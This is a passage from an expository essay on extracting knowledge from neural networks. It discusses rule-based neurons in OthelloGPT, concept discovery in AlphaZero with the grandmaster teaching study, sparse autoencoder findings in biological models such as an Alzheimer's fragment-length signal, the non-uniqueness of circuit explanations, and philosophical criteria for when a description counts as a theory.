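To find such rules automatically, the researchers fitted a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activity from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs that move flipped, and it applies at most four tests in a row. The researchers then collected every sequence of test results that leads to high activity. Each sequence is a list of conditions joined by "and", and the neuron's rule joins these lists with "or".

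In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The limit of four questions probably caused some of the failures. Confirming that a line of discs makes a move legal requires checking the empty square, each opposing disc and the disc at the far end, so a line with three opposing discs takes five checks.

The researchers also tested whether the trees describe what the neurons do for the network. When they replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons, its performance dropped sharply, especially for neurons in layers 5 and 6.

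In a more specific test, the researchers checked whether the neurons distinguish between different reasons a move is legal. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two lines of discs, either of which would make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched the first line, then compared the effect in positions where only the first line was present with the effect in positions where only the second was. The effects were weaker for the squares next to the centre, so they also reported results for the 48 squares outside the middle 4×4.

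| How far the move's probability fell | Matching line, 60 squares | Other line, 60 squares | Matching line, 48 squares | Other line, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

On the 48 squares, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value about ten times as often when the switched-off neurons matched the line as when they didn't. This is good evidence that the rules correctly describe at least part of how the network finds legal moves. But even when the neurons matched, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability about two-thirds of the time. Either the network has other ways to recognise the same line, or the trees missed some of the neurons that do it. In the addition network, however, removing ten directions left the network unable to answer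 at all.

### Flipping circuits and illegal moves

OthelloGPT has other mechanisms besides narrow rules about particular squares. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Maar (2025) identified "flip" circuits that carry changes in disc ownership from one move to later ones. These circuits work across the whole board and don't follow if-then rules, so decision trees fitted to single neurons can't capture them. They may be related to the representation of newly flipped discs that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found.

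If the network computes the board from many partial mechanisms, one can ask how it responds to a move that breaks the rules, since it never saw one in training. The score that Cao and colleagues used to detect such moves compares how far the activations after layer five travel from the previous move with the usual distance at that stage of a game. Let *g* be the number of standard deviations by which the distance is shorter than usual. The score for a move is

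√2 × (average of *g* over that move and the next three − average of *g* over the four moves before it).

A high score means the activations began to change less than usual at that point. The detector needs three more moves, so it can't flag a violation immediately.

The score ranked a random move that flanked nothing above a random legal move 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for moves onto occupied squares was 60%. Cao and colleagues also measured distances between sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. The best autoencoder raised the figure for all illegal moves combined from 68% to 75%.

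Of the two kinds of violation, a move onto an occupied square is easier to recognise from the list of moves, so a detector that responded to broken rules should find it at least as easily as a move that flanks nothing. A simpler explanation may be that the detector responds to how much the activations change. A move that flanks nothing also flips nothing, so the represented board changes less than it would after a legal move, and so do the activations. If this explanation is right, the detector is picking up a side effect of tracking the board, and it doesn't show that the network represents the rules.

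### A board that heuristics compute and read

OthelloGPT can have a world model of the board's state and rely on heuristics to build and use it. Some researchers present the heuristics as an alternative to a world model, but the two accounts are largely compatible. The rule about a4 uses moves to update the represented board, and the rules in layers 5 and 6 use the represented board to change the predicted moves. Researchers can read this intermediate board representation with linear probes and edit it. The definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed requires such a representation but sets no conditions on how the network computes it.

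Heuristics are an alternative to the world model only if they predict the next move from the previous moves without first computing the board state. Some of OthelloGPT's heuristics may do this late in the game, when the correct next moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board state.

On the output side, the difference between heuristics and the real rule of Othello is also smaller than it sounds. An empty square, a direction and a number of opposing discs together specify a line that makes a move legal. For the 60 playable squares, 960 such lines fit on the board. A network that checked all 960 would apply the legality rule perfectly. A conventional program would express the rule as a short loop over squares and directions, but it would make the same checks. A transformer's neurons work in parallel within a layer, so even a systematic method might look like hundreds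 of unrelated rules.

This also explains why editing the board works so well for positions that no legal game can reach. The lines in these positions are ordinary ones that appeared many times in training, so the network can handle such positions without one general procedure.

Building the board is harder than reading it. To work out exactly which discs a move flips, OthelloGPT needs the complete board from before that move, but it finishes computing that board only in its later layers. The early layers can't use it when they process the next move, because information in a transformer never flows back to an earlier layer. Approximate rules that correct one another are a natural way around this limit. They can also produce mistakes, which may partly explain why OthelloGPT puts more probability on illegal moves as the game goes on.

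None of this settles how general the Othello network's rules are. The addition network gave correct answers for the 70% of pairs it had never seen, so it can't have been using a list with a separate entry for each pair. Li and colleagues' test, which left out games with one of the opening moves, wasn't equivalent, because the remaining 20 million games almost certainly still included flips along every line. One could instead remove every training game in which a move flips discs along one particular line, such as a diagonal that ends at h8. If the network had learned each line separately, it should fail on that diagonal but succeed on the matching diagonals at the other three corners. If it succeeded on the missing diagonal too, its neurons would have something in common that a list of their separate rules leaves out. Lee and colleagues found structure shared across OthelloGPT's squares,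 which is a reason to think the network might succeed.

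## Extracting knowledge that people did not already have

Researchers who study networks that add numbers or play Othello already know how to add and know the rules of Othello. Similarly, physicists learned nothing new about gravitation when researchers extracted Newton's formula from a graph network. A network that outperforms people, or that trains on more data than anyone could read, might represent facts that nobody has noticed. To learn something new from it, researchers have to show that a feature is in the network, that it is true of the domain and that people didn't already know it. If people are to use the knowledge themselves, researchers also have to show that people can apply it.

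### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose a move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network represents concepts that human players use.

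The researchers counted anything a program can calculate from a position as a concept. Some concepts, such as king safety, came from the conventional chess program Stockfish 8, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many points in a training run of a million steps. Unlike OthelloGPT, AlphaZero receives the whole board as input, so they tested whether its layers made a concept easier for a probe to read than it was in the input. They also probed the untrained network for comparison.

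The probes read many concepts poorly until about training step 32,000, after which their accuracy rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy typically increased over the first ten layers or so and then levelled off. The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that from step 64,000 the probes explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. They did badly on some concepts, particularly those involving pawns.

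McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's expected result *v* from the pieces on the board:

*v* ≈ tanh(*w*₁ × pawns + *w*₂ × knights + *w*₃ × bishops + *w*₄ × rooks + *w*₅ × queens + *b*).

Each name stands for the player to move's count of that piece minus the opponent's, and tanh maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. After 128,000 steps, the fitted weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. When the researchers used broader concepts instead, the number and value of the pieces mattered early in training, and king safety became important only later.

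The former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, found the same order in the network's play before seeing the other results. The version from training step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of what the pieces are worth. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, he mainly noticed better king safety.

All of this is evidence that the concepts are in the network, although McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show only correlation, not whether the network uses them. The method also can't find new concepts, because someone has to program each concept before testing for it with a probe.

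Among the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off, the probe rated White's position too highly in 12, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The probe had apparently detected a half-finished exchange of queens. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to account for the next capture, because Stockfish's search does that separately.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that some human concepts also become harder to read in the deeper layers of a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers might contain concepts that people lack. The network might also have used the familiar concepts and then discarded them, or stored them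 in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Searching for concepts without naming them

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that nobody had programmed. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since a difference between two strong versions probably reflects an advanced concept.

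For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it favours and others that it considers worse. The researchers looked for a vector **v** that gives higher scores to the activations along the favoured line:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*.

Here **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the favoured line and the worse line, respectively. As in a sparse autoencoder, minimising ‖**v**‖₁ sets most entries of **v** to zero. The inequality is reversed for plans that prevent something. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the search presumably requires some minimum difference between the two sides.

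Suppose that the minimum is 1 and that a layer has only three activations.

| Step | Favoured line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 3, 4) | (0, 2, −3) |
| 2 | (3, 6, 1) | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 2, 1) |

The smallest suitable vector is (0, 0.5, 0). It gives zero weight to the first activation, which is the same in both lines, and to the third, which is lower in the favoured line at one step and higher at the next.

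The real layers have 16,384 activations, so there is nearly always a vector that separates a few dozen pairs of positions, even if the pairs have nothing meaningful in common. Finding one is very weak evidence of a concept, so the study depends on what Schut and colleagues did next.

They tested whether each concept was *teachable* to another network. They searched for new positions in which the concept's vector separated AlphaZero's favoured line from a worse one, and split these positions into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They kept a concept only if training the student on AlphaZero's answers to the training set improved its performance on the test set. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

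For comparison, Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less. This is good evidence that the selected positions have something useful in common. But students trained on a concept's positions also improved more at playing random positions than students trained on random positions did, so some of the benefit may come from the selected positions being more instructive in general.

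The remaining filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions of variation in the activations from each set. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions used, AlphaZero's directions reconstructed the concept's vector better than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that were left, so about 17 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

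The novelty score measures what is unusual in human games, which isn't quite the same as what people don't know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it, or they may avoid it because it is too risky for a person with limited time to calculate.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved one set of puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved a new set on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

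| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If teaching had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the result look much more certain. That standard error seems too low, because with whole-number changes in these proportions it can't be below about 0.3.

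More seriously, the study describes no comparison group for the grandmasters. The student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions, but every grandmaster studied the selected concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, though they think this is less likely for players who already do so routinely. A better test would teach each grandmaster some of the concepts and then set puzzles on all of them. If the players improved just as much on the concepts they hadn't studied, the improvement would not be due to learning the concepts.

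The study is therefore reasonable evidence that top players can learn from examples to find more of AlphaZero's moves, but much weaker evidence that they learned the concepts the vectors represent.

### Knowledge without a rule

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn hadn't moved.

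A second puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept is about exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term gains, but admit it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

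So people may be able to learn a concept from examples even if nobody can state it as a rule. Chess coaches often teach this way, using sets of puzzles on one theme. The vector is precise in the sense that anyone with AlphaZero can check whether a new position fits it. But without a readable rule, other players can't look for exceptions or work out why the idea succeeds.

The scores also can't show that the concepts are true of chess. They measure fidelity to AlphaZero, because a grandmaster's move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's moves are usually excellent, but some of its preferences are accidents of training. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared its replies in the Ruy Lopez, an opening where many experts consider two of Black's moves equally good. Before any search, two networks gave one move a probability of about 90%, and the other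 two gave similar probabilities to the other move. Someone who studied only one network might have concluded that its preferred move was clearly better. Finding the same concept in several training runs would help rule out such accidents, and a different strong chess program could check the individual moves.

### Rediscovered biology

Researchers have also begun to look for new knowledge in models trained on biological data, but most of what they report finding was already known. Goodfire, which studies the internals of neural networks, trained sparse autoencoders on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, and matched many of the resulting features to established biological concepts. One feature responds to prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in the DNA of bacteria.

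*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, independently tested that feature. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier based on Evo 2. The feature does track prophages, but less reliably than its label suggests. It is still a rediscovery, because biologists had to know what prophages are to recognise it.

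A match with known biology can also make it harder to notice what a model lacks. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined features extracted from two models trained on the gene activity of single cells. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched entries in biological databases. The paper then compared the features with data from experiments that suppress individual genes. Only 3 of 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that control the activity of other genes, had feature responses specific to the genes they control. The models seem to represent mainly which genes tend to be active together, so a biologist who treated their features as hypotheses about which gene controls which would usually be misled.

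### A new signal for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described a finding that appears to be new. It came from Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and its methylation (chemical marks that help control genes). Prima Mente had used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments circulating in the blood. The classifier was trained on data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

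Linear probes are of limited use here. They could recover the length of a DNA fragment from Pleiades's activations, but that is unsurprising because length is easy to count in the input. To find out which information the classifier relied on, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and estimated how much each of the autoencoder's features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

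Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths to detect tumours, but Goodfire says nobody had systematically explored them for Alzheimer's. Earlier work on Alzheimer's focused on methylation, which Goodfire had also expected to matter most.

To test the idea without Pleiades, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 in total. It kept the 11 that were consistently useful when it repeatedly resampled the original patients, and combined them in a simple weighted formula. It then built formulas from older kinds of measure in the same way and tested all the formulas on 25 people from a separate study. Each formula's score is the chance that it ranks a random patient above a random person without the disease, so guessing gives 0.5.

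| Measures in the formula | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The answers in this test came from diagnoses rather than from the network, which is a kind of check the chess study lacks. Fragment length predicted the disease better than chance in people whose data was not used to choose the measures. But with only 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to establish that length is a better signal than methylation.

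It also doesn't show why length predicts the disease. Goodfire notes that the signal could come from a confounder, such as a difference in how the samples were collected. A flaw in only the first study probably wouldn't have produced the same signal in the second, but a confounder present in both could have. The combined formula was no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease (0.51), which is some evidence that the signal isn't a general sign of brain disease.

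The formula's success doesn't validate Goodfire's account of Pleiades either, because fragment length could predict Alzheimer's even if the network relied on something else. Researchers could also have tried fragment lengths without Pleiades, since the measures are simple and cancer research had already suggested them. Goodfire calls the model's contribution "hypothesis triage", meaning it helped them decide which of many possible signals to test first. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way. Those could confirm that the signal is reliable, but finding out whether the disease itself changes the fragments will take laboratory experiments.

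## When a partial description counts as a theory of the domain

Goodfire's fragment-length formula could be right about Alzheimer's disease even if it is wrong about Pleiades, the network it came from. Conversely, a decision tree can match a network closely and so repeat its mistakes about the domain. An extracted description therefore depends on two links that need separate evidence, the *network link* between the description and the network and the *domain link* between the network and the domain.

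### What the two links guarantee

Suppose a decision tree agrees with a network on 950 of 1,000 test cases, and the network is right on 980. The tree can be wrong only on the 50 cases where it disagrees with the network and the 20 where the network is wrong, so it is right on at least 930, or 93%. At best, it corrects all 20 of the network's mistakes and is wrong on the other 30 cases where the two disagree, which makes it right on 97%.

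These limits apply only to cases from the same distribution as the test cases. If 5% of the test cases are Othello positions of one unusual kind, the tree could be wrong about all of them and still get these scores. The scores also don't measure how accurate the tree is on kinds of position that never appear in the test.

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues more generally that data covering only a small part of the possible cases can't establish what happens in the rest without further assumptions. In the orbit simulations by Liu and colleagues, for example, every star had the same value of *GM*, so a law in which force depends on the star's mass would fit the orbits as well as a law in which it doesn't. No analysis of a network trained on those orbits could show which law is right.

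Researchers can sometimes test a description directly against the domain. Lemos and colleagues did this with their formula for gravity, which predicted orbits better than the network it came from. In such cases, how well the description matches the network matters only for claims about the network. When nobody can independently check the answers, as in a very difficult chess position, the description's trustworthiness depends on both how well it matches the network and how well the network matches the domain.

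### Gaps and borrowed concepts

Most descriptions of networks leave a lot out. The decision trees for OthelloGPT, for example, fit fewer than half of the neurons in layer 5 well. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that switching off the neurons for one line of discs brought an illegal move into the network's top choices in only 0.6% of positions. That measure can miss large effects, because a legal move can lose most of its probability and still outrank illegal moves that have almost none. But the paper also concludes that its description is missing some of the mechanisms.

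A description with gaps can still be true of the cases it covers, and whether it specifies those cases matters more than whether it has gaps. Trees that fit 45% of neurons well are more useful, if we know which neurons those are, than trees that are right 45% of the time in cases we can't identify.

A description is also limited to the concepts it was given. The OthelloGPT trees could use only 320 features of the board and the latest move. A neuron that responded to the number of empty squares in a corner would probably have seemed to follow no rule. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the true contents of the board with the network's own representation of them. This suggests that the features suit the network, but it doesn't test for features that nobody listed.

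Choosing concepts in advance can also make a description much more informative. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes two systems trained on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned curves for the planet's position in the sky on each date. The other had to derive that position from an elliptical orbit. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) as 0.096 and its period as 687.05 days, compared with modern values of about 0.093 and 687. These estimates are good, but Freeborn supplied the ellipse, so they aren't evidence that a network would discover ellipses unaided.

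### Many descriptions of one network

Even when a description is complete, other descriptions may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual standards for explaining a network ever single out one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it, and Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

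One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that both inputs aren't 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Not both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | yes | no | no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 |
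| 1, 1 | yes | no | no | no | 0 |

Although the methods have different intermediate steps, a neuron's activations may not show which method a network uses, because the same activations can fit several steps. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. It detects "at least one" if the cut-off is 0.5 and "both" if the cut-off is 1.5.

In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, Méloux and colleagues found 85 *circuits*, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations. They also took two of 56 possible algorithms and searched the network for activations that responded to edits exactly as each algorithm's steps did. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions therefore don't always show which algorithm a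 network uses.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

XOR has only four possible inputs, which put few constraints on an explanation. When networks had to learn up to four functions at once, the number of explanations fell, so a network that must handle millions of Othello positions might also have fewer explanations. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

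Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in language models. The study used questions that take two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases found two subsets with no neurons in common that were each enough to change the preference.

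Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an intervention can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city over a wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. They therefore supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed whatever the question was, rather than information about the capital.

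The choice of examples matters too. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that small changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can appear faithful on the examples used to find them but fail on others.

All this is a serious problem for claims about how a network works, but less so for claims about the domain. Under McCormick's definition of identification, a question has a settled answer if every mechanism that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. The 85 circuits all compute XOR correctly, so they settle what XOR of 1 and 1 is, but not which logical steps the network takes. The rival accounts of modular addition also give the same answer for every sum.

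Méloux and colleagues say that people who want an explanation only for prediction and control may not need a unique one. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Those who want a unique explanation will need stricter standards, because choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

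### Many networks for one domain

Training the same kind of network again can also produce a different structure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that networks trained to combine rearrangements shared a general algorithm but used different representations depending on their random starting weights. A feature found in one network may therefore be an accident of that training run. AlphaZero's preferences between two equally good replies in the Ruy Lopez appear to be an example.

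Differences between networks matter most when they imply different answers about the domain. For undisturbed orbits, an ellipse and a force law can predict the same future positions. If a passing object gave the planet a sudden push, a network that computes the force from the last two positions could predict the new orbit after seeing two positions, but a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would make wrong predictions until the positions from before the push had dropped out of its context. If no training orbit includes a push, accurate prediction isn't enough to tell which kind of network was trained.

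McCormick compares such cases to the 19th-century theory that bad air causes disease. Foul places did have more disease, and cleaning them up often improved health, so the theory predicted well. To tell whether bad air or germs were the cause, scientists needed evidence from situations where only one was present, because more observations of the same kind could not have distinguished them. Mendel had better evidence about heredity because he controlled which plants he crossed and chose traits that took clearly distinct forms.

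### What philosophers ask of a theory

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a theory, but four requirements come up often.

*Scope* is the range of cases in which the description holds. A narrow scope is acceptable if people know its limits.

*Compression* means that the description is shorter than the facts it accounts for. Freeborn uses a standard measure in which a hypothesis *H* compresses the data *D* if

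*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*).

Here *L*(*H*) is the length of the hypothesis, *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data from it, and *L*(*D*) is the length of the data written out in full. There are 12,769 sums modulo 113, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so a full list takes about 87,000 bits. The rule "add the numbers and keep the remainder" takes a few hundred bits and needs no corrections.

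A partial description needs to do more than compress the data to count as a theory of the domain, because a misleading pattern can also be short. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* mentions an image classifier that relied on snowy backgrounds to tell wolves from dogs. A rule such as "snow means wolf" may compress a set of photographs very well.

*Unification* means that the same few principles account for many cases. Freeborn takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher and adds Ioannis Votsis's test that evidence for one part of a unified theory should also support the other parts. For example, observations of the Moon can support a claim about cannonballs if both follow from Newton's law. In a list of separate facts, evidence for one does not support the others.

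Finally, a theory should let us predict what would happen if things were different. A falling barometer predicts rain, but forcing the needle down doesn't make it rain. Pearl writes the chance of rain when the needle happens to be low as *P*(rain | needle low), and the chance when someone pushes it there as *P*(rain | do(needle low)). Researchers can test the effects of interventions on a network by editing its activations, but the results apply to the domain only if the network responds to changes as the domain would.

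### Is a tested fragment enough?

Biologists often work with partial mechanisms. They may know how one protein switches on one gene in one type of cell, and have confirmed it by blocking the protein, but be unable to explain most of what else the cell does. By the same standard, a tested description of part of a network's computation is already a theory of limited scope. McCormick's definition of a mechanism fits this view because it requires stable features that explain how a system responds to interventions, but doesn't set a minimum for how much of the system they must cover.

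This seems right when we are studying the network itself. Switching off neurons in OthelloGPT is like blocking a protein in a cell, and a successful result supports a partial theory of OthelloGPT. That theory is also a partial theory of Othello only if the mechanism describes the game too.

Sullivan concentrates on the domain link and calls a lack of evidence for it *link uncertainty*. The main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard and a coin moves whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated. The model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, but explaining how it actually arose requires evidence about real people's preferences. That evidence came only years later and was limited.

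Sullivan applies the same reasoning to three neural networks whose inner workings are about equally hard to understand. The first identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so this network can contribute to understanding, although it was trained mostly on images of white skin. The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records, but it apparently relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, so it is less clear what we can learn about disease from its predictions. The third predicts sexual orientation from dating photographs. Its creators took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used reflected grooming and photographic convention.

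Sullivan concludes that missing evidence about the domain limits understanding more than ignorance of a network's internals does. A climate scientist, for example, needn't know how a program computes factorials. The scientist can check the program's answers, though, because factorials have a short, well-known definition. Nobody has a comparably short definition of what Deep Patient computes. Finding out what a network relies on can show which evidence about the domain is missing, as Goodfire's analysis of Pleiades did.

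Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan has misidentified the obstacle. Networks learn from real data, so they are already connected to the world, unlike Schelling's coins. The obstacle is instead that people don't know the causes behind the correlations, which Jensen calls *mechanism uncertainty*. This fits the Alzheimer's result well, because nobody knows why fragment length predicts the disease.

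Other philosophers question whether an ordinary network represents its domain in the scientific sense. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* argues that scientists establish representation partly by interpreting a model, a step they usually skip with neural networks. They can supply this interpretation by designing the network around a theory. By that standard, the graph network that Lemos and colleagues built around Newton's laws of motion has a better claim to represent gravity than a transformer trained on orbit tokens. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan replies to this kind of worry by comparing networks to highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without closely resembling their targets.

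Freeborn gives criteria for saying that a system *understands* a property of its domain. The system must contain an adequate model of some aspect of the domain, and the model must track the property without memorising it. Stable conventions must connect the model to the domain, such as the convention that each of OthelloGPT's symbols stands for a square. The system must also be able to use the model to derive predictions. Freeborn concludes that the modular addition network and OthelloGPT both qualify.

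These criteria are lenient. Even the system that only fitted curves to Mars's position meets them to a minimal degree. They also concern what the network can do, not what people can learn from it. Freeborn counts probes as the researcher's tools rather than part of the system, so a network could meet every criterion without anyone gaining a theory. Scientists ideally want a theory that they can write down, that derives facts from something more basic and that unifies many cases. Freeborn's *fractured understanding hypothesis* is that networks usually fall short of this because they combine many patterns that each work locally. Extraction can help people write the patterns down, but it doesn't make them more unified.

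Sceptics see such a patchwork as a record of the training data. Their worry is reasonable, since the wolf classifier's rule worked only because of how people had chosen the photographs. But a heuristic can also capture something true of the domain. Freeborn suggests testing for this by changing a case in ways that preserve the relevant structure and checking whether the prediction still holds.

Othello allows a simple version of this test. Rotating the board by half a turn changes the opening f5 into c4 and leaves the starting position unchanged. White's legal replies to f5 are d6, f4 and f6, so the replies to c4 must be e3, c5 and c3. A rule about flanking discs gives the replies to both openings, but a list of the replies to f5 is useless after c4. The length of a description is another clue, because a record of the data grows with every new game, while the list of lines that can make a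 move legal stays at 960 entries.

### Five cases compared

The table applies these requirements to the descriptions from earlier sections. The orbit models need two rows because the methods had opposite results.

| Description | Network link | Domain link | Scope | Compression and unification | What-if questions | Theory of the domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition by rotation | strong | right on new sums | all sums modulo 113 | one short rule | answers them | yes |
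| OthelloGPT's neuron rules | partial | strong for legal moves | particular lines of discs | short rules, but a long list | legal moves, not flips | partly |
| TaxiGPT's map | strong | nearly complete | Manhattan | compact, but little unified | new routes and closed streets | a map more than a theory |
| Orbit transformer's force formulas | weak | poor for forces | none established | short, but inconsistent | wrong answers | no |
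| Graph network's force formula | approximate | formula tested directly | solar system orbits | one short law | answers them | yes |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | moderate | strong play, concepts barely tested | selected positions | no readable rule | only by consulting AlphaZero | not yet |

Modular addition is the clearest success. Removal tests support the claim that the network works as described, and it follows from the angle-addition formula that the correct answer gets the highest score. As a theory of modular addition, though, the description is needlessly complicated, because "add and keep the remainder" covers the same cases.

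OthelloGPT's neuron rules have to be judged one at a time. In Othello, a move to c5 is always legal when c5 is empty, d5 holds an opponent's disc and e5 holds the player's own, so a rule to that effect is a small part of a theory of legal moves. The rule about a4 ignores who owns the discs and is sometimes false, so it describes only the network.

A list of true rules would not be unified, but a reader could notice that many of them describe the same pattern in different places and replace those with one general rule. That would give people a better theory of Othello, but it would not show that the network uses the general rule. The trees explain much less about how moves change the board, so they are not a theory of the whole game.

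TaxiGPT's map is accurate for most streets, and edits show that the network uses it. Storing both ends and the direction of each of the 9,846 streets takes about 34 kilobytes, and this information determines the legal turns in all 91 million training routes. A person can also use the map to answer questions that TaxiGPT might get wrong, such as how to get around a closed street, by deleting the street and planning another route.

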